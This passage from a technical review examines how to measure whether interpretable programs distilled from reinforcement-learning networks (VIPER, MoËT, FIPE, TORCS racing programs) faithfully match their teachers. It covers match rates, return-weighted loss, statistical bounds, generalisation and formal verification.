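$$Q(s, a) = \log \pi_N(a \mid s)$$

The weight then measures the teacher's confidence. It is 6.9 if the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and 0.4 if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The substitute comes from a theory in which better actions get exponentially higher probabilities. But a real teacher may give one push a probability near 1 even when the choice makes no difference to the outcome, and VIPER would then treat that state as critical.

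### Equal returns from different behaviour

Even with perfect Q-values, a program can have a weighted loss of zero and still act differently from its teacher wherever several actions are equally good. The loss therefore measures how close the program's results are to the teacher's and can miss differences in behaviour.

The pole-balancing study by Al-Tamari and Kadour shows how large the difference can be. Their teacher earned the maximum return in every evaluation episode, using smooth forces and hardly moving the cart. The decision tree switched rapidly but earned the same return, so by the lemma its average loss was zero. The tree is a good substitute if an engineer only needs the pole to stay up, but it is misleading as an explanation of how the network balances the pole.

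The loss can also be negative, because a program may do better than its teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports returns for trees distilled from ready-made teachers on seven tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the teacher 8,898. But on one version of LunarLander, the tree averaged 233 and the teacher 149, so the return lost was −84. A program with a loss of −84 is no more faithful than one with a loss of 84, since both must have acted differently from their teachers. Gains and losses can also cancel out, so a program that gains 10 points in half its runs and loses 10 in the other half has an average loss of zero.

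A program can also be close to the network but perform much worse. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found this in networks that predict numbers rather than choose sequences of actions. Linear formulas that closely approximated a network's outputs predicted the data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data. The network's accuracy apparently came from the small part of its output that the formulas missed.

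Evaluators should therefore report the match rate and the weighted loss together. Counting disagreements by how much each one loses would be more informative. For example, an evaluator could report that a program differs from its teacher on 5 per cent of its own steps, but that only one in a hundred of those disagreements loses more than a point.

### Return and match rate in MoËT

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) compared programs on both return and match rate. Its method, short for "mixture of expert trees", combines several decision trees using linear formulas that determine how much each tree counts in a given state. In a stricter version, the formulas select a single tree. MoËT can represent a slanting boundary between two actions directly, whereas an ordinary tree can only approximate one with a series of steps because it tests one variable at a time.

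They used five tasks: CartPole, MountainCar, LunarLander, Pong and Acrobot (in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a bar). For each task, they trained at least five VIPER trees at each depth, increasing the depth until it stopped helping. They then kept the Pareto front of these trees and the MoËT programs, meaning the programs that no other program beats on both return and match rate.

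On CartPole, the best programs of every kind earned the maximum return of 200. The VIPER tree on the front had a depth of 6 and matched the teacher 97 per cent of the time. The MoËT programs matched it more than 99 per cent of the time, and one of them amounts to a single rule, which is to push right if

$$2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64\theta + 25.33\omega > -1$$

and left otherwise, where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. Over 200 steps, the tree disagrees with the teacher about six times and the rule at most about twice. None of these disagreements costs anything, so a comparison by return alone would miss the difference. Pong gave a similar result, with a score of 21 for every kind of program and a higher match rate for MoËT.

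MoËT also did better on both measures on Acrobot and LunarLander, while on MountainCar a few VIPER trees remained on the combined front. On LunarLander, the teacher averaged 190.9, the best VIPER tree about 215 and the best MoËT program over 260. The teacher was a Q-network. If it always takes the action with its highest Q-value, as such networks normally do in tests, a loss computed from its Q-values will be zero or more for any program, including these two, which outscored the teacher by about 24 and 69 points.

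Choosing the best of many programs favours those that were lucky in testing, so Vasic and colleagues ran the selected ones again. The CartPole and Pong results hardly changed. On the other three tasks, most of the programs on the combined front stayed there, and MoËT still beat VIPER in most cases. They define fidelity as the percentage of times the student does what the teacher would do. The main gap in the study is that they don't specify whether the student or the teacher is in control during this measurement. This probably makes little difference on CartPole and Pong, because the match rates are high and the returns are equal, but it could make a large difference on LunarLander, where the programs outperform the teacher.

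The more recent *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports both a match rate and a measure of safety. It distilled networks that steer small groups of simulated drones into decision trees, which matched the networks on 97.9 per cent of decisions, or all but about four per drone in a 200-step run. For seven drones, the calculated upper limit on the chance of a collision was 0.41 per cent, and simulation gave 0.38 per cent. The mismatches seem to have had little effect on collisions, but the match rate is unweighted, so it doesn't show whether they occurred in open space or close to another drone.

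### Adding a penalty for disagreement

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, put cost and agreement into one training objective. They object that VIPER's weighting only separates right actions from wrong ones, so they give each action its own cost. They also use only states from the teacher's runs, because states that the teacher never meets can change the structure of the tree. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of such states, the tree-fitting algorithm tries to minimise

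$$\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( V_N(s) - Q_N(s, e(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[e(s) \neq e_N(s)] \Big)$$

The first part is VIPER's loss, and $\alpha$ is a fixed penalty for each mismatch. If the teacher has no Q-values, they assume that its action probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q)$. The first part then reduces to $-\log \pi_N(e(s) \mid s)$, which measures how unlikely the teacher was to take the program's action. So for these teachers, the first part is only another measure of agreement.

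The penalty turned out to be necessary for small trees. These are some of the average returns on CartPole, where the maximum is 200:

| Nodes in the tree | Mismatches only (behavioural cloning) | Cost only | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

Li and colleagues explain that a small tree can't follow the teacher closely, so it soon leaves the states on which they computed the cost. The "always right" program in the seven-position example has the same problem, because its loss on the teacher's states is zero no matter how much reward it earns on its own. Penalizing mismatches keeps the program nearer to the states where the cost is valid.

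They report the highest return in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size, on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot. That count uses the best of four variants of their method for each combination, and they chose $\alpha$ by return; both choices favour their method. Each of the two variants with a penalty beat both behavioural cloning and a version of VIPER without added data in at most 11 of the 18 combinations. The teachers' returns for MountainCar (−63.2) and Acrobot (−102.0) also look swapped, since the MoËT study's teachers earned −105.27 and −68.60 on the same tasks. A swap would affect how much return the trees appear to lose.

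On Pong, Li and colleagues measured how much the states each tree visited differed from the teacher's. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of states that is near zero when they have the same distribution. With all trees limited to a size of 80, their method played about as well as VIPER but visited states closer to the teacher's, with a distance of 0.0871 compared with VIPER's 0.3445.

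They report that VIPER without added data was about as faithful as their method but scored −7.6, while standard VIPER scored 21. If faithfulness here refers to the same distance, visiting much the same states as the teacher did not ensure good play. Missing the ball takes only a few frames, which barely change an average over a whole game.

### FIPE and StarCraft II

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, consider programs used as explanations. If the program's action differs from the network's, the program can't explain what the network did, however good its own action is. They argue that VIPER favours reward over fidelity because its loss has no separate term for agreement. This criticism is fair for the loss $\ell$, which ignores disagreements that lose no reward, but less so for the resampling, since the weight $w$ penalises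 every mismatch in a state where some action would be harmful.

Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return:

$$R = U - \eta\,\big(\pi_N(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

where $U$ is the discounted return, $\pi_N$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that teacher and program give the action, and $\eta$ sets the importance of fidelity. In practice, FIPE uses this score to choose between programs. After each round of data collection it fits a new program, keeps it if it scores higher than the old one, and maintains a ranked list of at most ten programs.

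Liu and colleagues tested it on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They trained each method from scratch ten times and tested each result in 20 episodes. "Consistency" is the action-match rate, which their formula averages over the teacher's states. Two of the battles, with three and eight soldiers on each side, gave these results:

| Program | Wins, 3 soldiers | Consistency, 3 soldiers | Wins, 8 soldiers | Consistency, 8 soldiers |
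|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE, tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

The last two rows replace the tree with other standard classifiers, which are harder to read. With three soldiers, FIPE's tree matches the teacher much more often than the other two trees and also wins more often. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but not for the penalty in particular, because FIPE also has its own way of selecting programs. A run with $\eta = 0$ would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

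With eight soldiers, consistency barely predicts how often a program wins. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine differ by 0.4 percentage points in consistency, but one wins 0.7 per cent of its battles and the other 78.8 per cent. FIPE's tree has the highest consistency and wins fewer than a quarter of its battles. Most of the disagreements that decide these battles must be among the 21 to 24 per cent of decisions on which each program differs from the teacher.

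VIPER does worst here, which is odd because its weighting is supposed to protect return. Liu and colleagues think it discards too many useful examples when it resamples. Another cause may be the teacher, a Q-Mix network, which learns one value for the whole team and scores each soldier's actions mainly to rank them. If VIPER took its weights from those scores, the differences between them would not measure differences in return, and the states with the largest weights might not have been the critical ones.

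Liu and colleagues also average consistency and rescaled reward into a single score. This score is a poor summary for these programs, because a program that copies the teacher and loses can score the same as one that acts differently and wins.

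## Why agreement on recorded runs may not carry over

All the scores described so far, weighted or not, come from one set of recorded states. A program can match its teacher on all of those states and still act differently on the next run. Some parts of the program may never run on the recorded states. The recording also contains far fewer independent tests than steps, and the program and teacher may respond differently to inputs outside the range it covers.

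### Branches that never run

The TORCS acceleration program uses one formula when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and another everywhere else. If a car completes a lap without leaving that narrow band, only the `then` branch runs, so the program would get the same score whatever formula the `else` branch contained. If that formula were "full throttle", the error would not show until the car drifted a centimetre to one side.

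A real lap is more likely to miss the `then` branch, because the band is only about a centimetre wide. A car that crosses the centre line at a sideways speed of 1 metre per second moves two centimetres between decisions, so about half its crossings leave no recorded state inside the band. A lap with twenty crossings would test the `then` branch about ten times in 5,500 decisions. Even if that branch were wrong all ten times, the match rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

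Lap times on the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, also can't show whether the program needs a second branch, let alone whether the branch is right. When Verma and colleagues repeated their search with if-then-else conditions forbidden, the resulting program took 61.60 seconds a lap there, compared with 61.56 for the branching one. On Aalborg the gap was larger, with laps of 2 minutes 45 seconds and 2 minutes 39 seconds respectively.

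*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem in general terms. It defines an interpretability task by a set of candidate explanations, a distribution of queries and a measure of error, and asks whether the queries could distinguish the candidates even in principle. For a distilled program, the candidates are all the programs that the sketch allows, and the queries are the recorded histories. If two programs differ only in a branch that the teacher's laps never reach, the evaluator can't distinguish them by recording more such laps and needs to test them on different states.

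The simplest precaution is to count how many recorded states reach each branch and report the counts with the score. Software testers do something similar when they measure branch coverage. If a count is zero, the evaluator can delete the branch or start some runs in states that trigger it.

Large trees can have few validation examples per leaf. The drone study, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, reports about 1,801 leaves per tree at depth 15 and 4,201 at depth 20. Its 20,000 validation examples average about eleven per leaf for the smaller trees and fewer than five for the larger ones. Some leaves surely receive many more examples than others, so many may have received none. The overall match rate mostly reflects the leaves that receive the most examples.

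Counting branches won't reveal that a program uses the wrong input. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so their heights nearly always rise and fall together. A program that tracks the paddle will therefore choose much the same actions in ordinary play as one that tracks the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. They built it because earlier research had found that both neural and symbolic agents rely on the opponent's position and lose points when its behaviour changes.

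The altered game would also be a good test for a distilled program, but only if the evaluator compares actions. Blüml and colleagues compare scores. A program and its teacher might score badly because they both follow the paddle, or for unrelated reasons, and an evaluator couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

### One run is one test

Suppose program and teacher agree at every step of $n$ recorded runs. How likely is a disagreement in the next one? If each run has a chance $p$ of containing at least one, and the runs are independent, the chance of finding none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 0.05:

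$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is there because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

| Runs without a disagreement | Exact bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The approximation is useless for a single run, where the exact bound is 0.95. A program that disagrees with its teacher somewhere on 95 per cent of its laps still has a one in 20 chance of completing a lap with no disagreement. This matters for TORCS, where the teacher was recorded for a single lap.

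Counting decisions instead of laps does not tighten the bound on the chance of a disagreement in the next lap. With 5,500 matching decisions, the formula gives a bound of 3/5,500, or one disagreement in about 1,800 decisions. A program that disagrees at that rate will average about three disagreements in a lap of 5,500 decisions. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one disagreement in the next lap is 95 per cent, as before.

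Decisions from the same run aren't independent either. For a match rate, survey statisticians' correction for clustered samples gives an idea of the effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of states, $m$ is the number of states from each run, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results at two steps of the same run. The drone study took 100,000 training examples from 1,000 episodes, or 100 per episode. If the 20,000 validation examples came at the same rate and $\rho$ was 0.1, they gave as much information about the match rate as about 1,800 independent examples. The standard error of the 97.9 per cent match rate would then be 0.33 percentage points instead of 0.10. The estimate would still be precise because there were many episodes. With a single lap, however, $\rho$ is unknown, because estimating it requires comparing runs.

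Tests on independently drawn inputs avoid this problem. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, one formula disagreed with a simulated creature's network on three of 512 random percepts. If the draws were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 1.5 per cent. This bound applies only to percepts drawn the same way.

Fixed starting positions can make the number of independent runs much smaller than the number of recordings. If the simulator and the driver are both deterministic and every run starts from the same position, a hundred recordings contain the same lap a hundred times, and $n$ is 1. This may have happened in the image-based racing experiments, where the frame totals suggested identical laps. With five fixed starting positions, there are at most five different runs. If the car will only ever start from those five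 positions on the same track, one recording from each covers every case and no bound is needed. Those recordings don't establish agreement from any other starting position, and the $3/n$ formula doesn't apply unless the evaluator draws starting positions at random from those that will occur in use.

In TORCS, the starting position has some effect. Verma and colleagues treat two programs as equally good if their lap times differ by less than a second, because different starting positions could explain such a gap. They measured lap times over three-lap races. The second and third laps begin at speed, wherever the previous lap left the car, so each race counts as one run.

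### Outside the recorded range

Even many independent runs cover only the conditions in which they were recorded. Outside those conditions, the program's behavior depends largely on its form, so a formula, a tree and a network that agree on every recorded state can behave very differently.

Suppose a network steers back towards the centre line with strength $\tanh(0.8x)$, where $x$ is the distance from the line and the edge of the track is at $x = 1$. $\tanh$ is nearly a straight line for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. In the recorded laps, $x$ goes up to 0.3. One program uses the formula $0.8x$, and another is a decision tree whose outermost leaf covers everything beyond 0.25.

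| Distance from the line | Network | Linear formula | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (limit of the recording) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1 (edge of the track) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 3 (far off the track) | 0.98 | 2.40 | 0.22 |

The linear program's output keeps growing, while the tree keeps repeating its last value. If the simulator clips steering at 1, the linear program ends up close to the network, and the tree barely steers. Without clipping, the linear program would be furthest off at a distance of 3. Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration program's output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for ordinary sensor readings, but remarked that this bound isn't very useful in TORCS because the simulator clips the output anyway. On hardware that doesn't clip, such a wide range would be a reason for concern.

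The network in this example is unusually simple. Many networks use rectified linear units, which make the output piecewise linear. Far enough out in any direction, the output also follows a straight line, but its slope depends on weights fitted to quite different inputs, so the network might steer the car back to the track or further away from it.

Verma and colleagues tested one kind of unfamiliar input by randomly blocking the sensors for engine speed and track position, so that they sometimes returned a null reading. When each reading was blocked half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 71 metres on Aalborg, while the program went 1,976 and 1,477 metres. When each was blocked 90 per cent of the time, both did badly, although the program still went about ten times as far. The network did worse even though it had 27 other sensors and the acceleration program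 had none. Presumably it had never received null readings in training.

Networks sometimes behave predictably on unfamiliar inputs. Many of the random percepts given to the simulated creature's network would never occur on the map where it evolved, yet four of its eleven inputs were enough to predict almost every action. This was one example from a preliminary experiment, and every input stayed between 0 and 1, so it is weak evidence about inputs outside the normal range.

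If the teacher network will stay in control, the fidelity score means the same thing in states outside its training as it does elsewhere. People will want the program to predict what the network does in strange situations, including its mistakes, so a program that drives sensibly where the network would crash is a bad predictor.

If the program will replace the network, it is much less clear why it should copy an output that training never shaped. A useful check is to train several teachers that differ only in their random seed and see whether they agree in the new states. If they agree and the program differs, the program has missed something that training reliably produces. If the teachers choose different actions, the program can't match them all, and a mismatch with one of them is weak evidence about the quality of the distillation.

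### Four unseen tracks

The best-known evidence on this question is a transfer test by Verma and colleagues, who ran each of their networks and programs from the two training tracks on two other tracks of comparable difficulty, without further training.

| Trained on | New track | Network | Program's lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1 min 41 s |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1 min 52 s |
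| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3 min 17 s |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Crashed after 3,232 m | 3 min 20 s |

The programs finished on all four tracks, while the networks finished on none. The programs drove better, but this lowered their fidelity, because a perfect copy would have crashed where the network did. The result is a good reason to use the program to drive the car, but a problem for using it to explain the network. Anyone who used the program to predict the network's performance on E-Road would have expected a complete lap.

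Verma and colleagues didn't measure how closely the program and the network agreed on the new tracks. They could have let the program drive and computed the network's action at every step, as they did during training. That would have shown whether the two actions differed throughout or only before a few sharp bends.

Four tracks are also a small sample. The sample size is the number of tracks, not laps or decisions, and each program ran on only two new ones. By the formula above, success on both gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the chance of failing on the next track, and even this bound assumes the tracks were chosen at random.

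Students have outperformed their teachers on unseen cases in later work too. Dmitruka and Freivalds ran their power-grid tree on 100 held-out episodes. It kept the grid running to the end in 59 of them, compared with 37 for the network it came from, and earned 23 per cent more reward, although it matched the network in only 78.3 per cent of test states. It would be useful to compare the tree with a constant program that always chooses action 147. If that program also completed about 59 episodes, little of the gain would come from what the tree had learned from its teacher.

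### What the program form contributes

Verma and colleagues attribute the transfer to the programs' form, and suggest that a well-designed sketch keeps a policy from adapting too closely to one track. But their programs also drove more slowly than the networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that speed was the real cause, since a slow car copes better with sharper bends. They tested this by training new networks on a more cautious reward:

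$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ and $\theta$ are as in the earlier TORCS reward and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments correspond to $\beta = 1$, and the cautious reward has $\beta = 0.5$. For a car pointing straight along the track, the formula reduces to $V(\beta - |d|)$. If $d$ is 1 at the edge, as in the earlier formula, then with $\beta = 1$ going faster pays anywhere on the track. With $\beta = 0.5$ it pays only within the middle half, and a car further out loses reward by speeding up.

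The change allowed many networks to generalise. Of 30 networks trained on CG-Speedway-1, 13 learned to complete a lap there. Ten of those also finished on CG Track 2, and nine on E-Road. Of 15 trained on Aalborg, only four learned the track, but all four finished on both Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. They were also faster than the program, averaging 2 minutes 46 seconds on Ruudskogen, where the program took 3 minutes 20 seconds.

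These networks had the same 29 sensors as before, so a network can generalise on this benchmark without being turned into a program or losing any inputs. The original crashes don't show that networks in general are bad at new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that if the search found programs that earned more reward on the training track, those programs would not generalise.

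Low speed can't be the only reason the program succeeded on new tracks, however. On CG-Speedway-1 it took just under 1 minute 2 seconds a lap, which is closer to the original network's 54 seconds than to the cautious networks' 1 minute 17 seconds. Yet it succeeded on both new tracks with all three seeds, while a quarter or more of the cautious networks failed. More than half of the networks had also failed to learn the training track at all. The program's form may have helped it on the new tracks, as may its small number of inputs.

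Rajabpour and colleagues directly tested how policies handle unfamiliar inputs in Karel, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid and handles markers. Their programs were found by searching for high return, not distilled from a network. All policies learned on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells and then ran on grids of 100 by 100. A network that saw the whole grid solved the small mazes perfectly but scored 0 on the large ones. A simpler network that saw only the neighbouring cells and its own last action scored 1.00 on both. On the TopOff task, the simpler network kept its perfect score on the large grid, while the programs' average fell from 0.81 to 0.21. On the Harvester task, neither the networks nor the programs coped with the large grid.

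A third benchmark gave a mixed result. The task is to drive out of a parking space, which is tighter in the test than in training. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did, but on average the networks solved slightly more cases (18 per cent against 16). The networks' success rate had dropped from 86 per cent in training, and the programs' from 26 per cent. The programs generalised better if measured by the size of the drop, but average success in the tighter space was similar for both.

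Blüml and colleagues' Atari tests also compare agents that receive different inputs. The researchers changed 15 games in ways meant mostly to make them easier, and human players scored considerably higher on 11 of the changed versions. IMPALA, a well-known network agent, lost more than half of its performance on ten, while agents based on decision trees lost less than 30 per cent on nine. But IMPALA reads pixels, whereas the trees read the positions of objects, and a change of colour hardly affects an agent that reads positions, whatever form its policy takes. When the change affected how the game played, the object-based agents, including the trees, mostly lost a lot of performance too.

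Copying can also improve generalisation by itself. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distilled trained networks into fresh networks, using only states that the teacher had visited, and then tested them in environments that neither had seen. The student's gap between training and test performance was consistently no larger than the teacher's, and in many environments the student scored significantly higher in the test, though the size of the effect varied a lot between environments. Since these students were networks too, a program that generalises better than its teacher doesn't necessarily do so because it is a program.

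This is relevant to the LunarLander tree that outscored its teacher by 84 points. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* suggests that the teacher may have been overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. That is possible, but the tree was allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and copying the teacher into a second network might have produced the same gain. To attribute an advantage to the program form, an experimenter needs to compare the program with a network that has the same inputs, copies the same teacher and, in a racing game, drives at about the same speed. Neither Verma and colleagues nor Rajabpour and colleagues ran that comparison on TORCS.

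The cautious networks are also a reason to train several teachers. Thirteen networks trained with the same method and reward all completed laps of CG-Speedway-1, but only ten finished on the new track, CG Track 2. A program that closely copied one of those ten on the new track would be unfaithful to any of the other three, whatever its score on CG-Speedway-1.

### Tests on other kinds of network

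None of these racing studies compared agreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison for language models. It simplified only one part of each model, whereas distillation replaces the whole network. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about distilled programs.

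Friedman and colleagues first trained models to complete sequences of nested brackets, using 20 kinds of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. After `([`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `]`. The models find the bracket that needs closing through attention, which compares vectors to determine which earlier symbols to draw on. Friedman and colleagues compressed these vectors to fewer dimensions, as researchers often do to make them easier to interpret, and checked whether the compressed model still made the same predictions.

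On familiar bracket patterns, a model compressed to four dimensions agreed with the original almost 100 per cent of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model differed from it considerably. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original got about 75 per cent right. A compressed version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Judging by the errors, the compressed vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that mattered only in harder cases.

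Another simplification made the model put all its attention on a single earlier symbol. This version matched the original closely in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. As with the TORCS programs, the simpler version did better on unfamiliar inputs, so it misrepresented how the original behaves on them.

The size of the gap depended on what changed. In larger models trained on Java code, agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but did not clearly fall on Java with deeper nesting. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. A program that stays faithful under one kind of change may not stay faithful under another, so an evaluator has to test the changes that are likely to occur.

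*Faithful to What?* includes a smaller test on predicting Californian house prices. A network and a linear copy of it learned from the middle 80 per cent of the income range. The copy's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that range and almost the same in the richest tenth, but only 0.289 in the poorest tenth. The paper concludes that the network is highly nonlinear at low incomes. Part of the drop may come from R² itself, if the network's outputs vary less there.

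In the middle range, the network predicted prices better than its copy, with a typical error of 0.52 against 0.72. In the richest tenth, the network's error rose to 0.93 and the copy's to only 0.84, so the copy predicted better there, although its fidelity had hardly changed. Which of the two performs better can therefore change even when the fidelity score is stable.

High accuracy on familiar data does not always show which rule a network has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify bracket sequences as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid sequence was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy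 on familiar data.

Li and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, so the two rules give opposite answers. Some networks rejected nearly all of these sequences and others accepted nearly all. Which rule a network followed depended on its depth, weight decay (a training setting), and the random seed. A program distilled on the familiar data could match every one of these networks perfectly and still mispredict half of the networks on the new sequences.

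A third group of networks classified the new sequences by their first symbol alone. They can't have been using that rule on the familiar data, where it would misclassify half of the invalid sequences. In effect, they had a branch that ran only on unfamiliar inputs, so no recording of their normal behaviour could have revealed it.

Some of the networks' attention components followed the nesting structure even on familiar sequences, and networks with such components usually went on to apply the nesting rule to new ones. This was a correlation, and switching off some of these components made a network follow the nesting rule more, not less. Still, the components helped to predict behaviour that the networks' answers on familiar sequences could not. Distillation methods that record only a teacher's inputs and outputs discard this kind of evidence.

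## Checking agreement over every input

However many states an evaluator tests, the program and the teacher may still disagree in one that the test left out. To rule this out, the evaluator has to prove a statement about every state at once. For policies with a numerical output, the statement is

$$|e(s) - e_N(s)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } s \in R$$

where $R$ is a region, such as all states with the car on the track, and $\delta$ is now the largest difference in output that the evaluator will accept. If the program has memory, $R$ is a set of histories.

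### From tested states to the states between them

If neither policy's output can change quickly, a test at one state also limits the gap at its neighbours. Suppose the program's output changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of change in the input, and the teacher's by at most $L_N$. Then at any state $s$ within a distance $r$ of a tested state $s'$,

$$|e(s) - e_N(s)| \le |e(s') - e_N(s')| + (L_e + L_N)\,r$$

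because the two outputs can have moved apart by at most $L_e r$ and $L_N r$. If every state in $R$ is within $r$ of some tested state, the largest tested gap plus $(L_e + L_N)r$ is a bound for the whole region.

Cart-pole has four state variables. Rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 and dividing it into ten equal intervals gives a grid of $10^4$ cells, and a computer can test the centre of every cell almost instantly. Every state is then within 0.05 of a tested one in each variable. If $L_e$ and $L_N$ are both 2, the extra term is 0.2, which is a lot for outputs between −1 and 1. Using a hundred intervals per variable would reduce it to 0.02 but require $10^8$ tests. For the 29 TORCS sensors, even ten intervals per sensor would require $10^{29}$ tests, which would take about three trillion years at a billion tests a second.

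It is also hard to find good values for the constants. The steepest slope between tested states may be too low for $L_N$, because the network may be steeper somewhere else. Multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input gives a safe value, but it is usually far larger than necessary. The TORCS acceleration program is also steep, because of its damping term. If every engine-speed reading can shift by $r$, the program's output can change by almost $102r$. Keeping this change below 0.1 requires dividing the range of each of the two latest readings into about 500 cells.

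The condition fails where a branch makes the program's output jump. The acceleration program's output jumps by 0.16 when the car enters the strip within 0.001 of the centre line, however small the movement, so no value of $L_e$ is large enough. Covering each branch's region separately, with its own tested states, solves this. A uniform grid can miss a region. With ten cells across the track, the tested positions nearest the centre line are at ±0.1, so the test would never run the `then` branch. A decision-tree leaf that outputs a fixed value has an $L_e$ of 0, which leaves only the teacher's constant to find.

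For discrete actions, if the teacher's best action scores $m$ higher than the next best at some state, and no action's score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the teacher's choice can't change within a distance of $m/(2L)$ of that state. This lead falls to zero at the boundary between two choices, so any grid leaves a band of states around the boundary where agreement is unproven.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

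Another approach is to write both policies as constraints and use a solver to search $R$ for a state where their outputs differ by more than $\delta$. If the solver finds one, the evaluator can examine the disagreement. If it proves that none exists, the outputs differ by at most $\delta$ throughout $R$.

For example, suppose a network steers according to the car's distance $x$ from the centre line, with $x$ between 0 and 1:

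$$e_N(x) = 0.8\max(0, x) - 0.5\max(0, x - 0.6)$$

The program uses $e(x) = 0.7x$. Each $\max$ is a rectified linear unit with two cases, depending on whether its input is positive. Up to $x = 0.6$, only the first unit is active, and the gap between the network's output and the program's is $0.1x$, which is at most 0.06. Beyond 0.6, both units are active and the network's output is $0.3x + 0.3$. The gap shrinks to zero at $x = 0.75$, where the two outputs cross, and then grows to 0.1 at the edge of the track. So a query with $\delta = 0.08$ has a solution, such as $x = 0.98$, but a query with $\delta = 0.1$ has none.

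A network with $n$ such units can have up to $2^n$ cases. The TORCS teacher had at least 1,800 units, so no solver could check its cases one by one. Modern verifiers first compute rough limits on each unit's input over the whole region. A unit whose input can't change sign has only one case. If the resulting limits on the output are too loose to decide the query, the verifier splits the region or a unit's cases and tries again. The problem is still NP-hard, so some queries may take impractically long.

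Vasic and colleagues proposed several queries of this kind for their MoËT programs. A user could ask for the inputs on which two models differ, for the nearest input that changes a prediction, or whether two models are equivalent, either in general or for one action. They argued that encoding a neural network directly would not scale to any reasonable size because it requires non-linear arithmetic. Networks with smooth units such as $\tanh$ do require it, but a network of rectified linear units needs only linear arithmetic and is hard to check because of the number of combinations of active and inactive units.

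In the experiments, the solver checked a safety property of the CartPole program, not the program's agreement with its teacher. Programs made of two trees took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds to verify, and those made of eight took up to 336 seconds.

Checking whether a tree and a network are exactly equivalent is rarely worthwhile. An ordinary tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes and a network's usually don't, so the solver will almost always find a disagreement near some boundary. It is more useful to check how much the two can differ, or which parts of the region contain no disagreement.

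### What network verifiers can handle

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to measure how far a Pong state could change before a network with seven inputs chose another action. Four states took between 12 and 649 seconds each, and the fifth hadn't finished after an hour. The same calculation for their 769-node tree took under 3 seconds per state.

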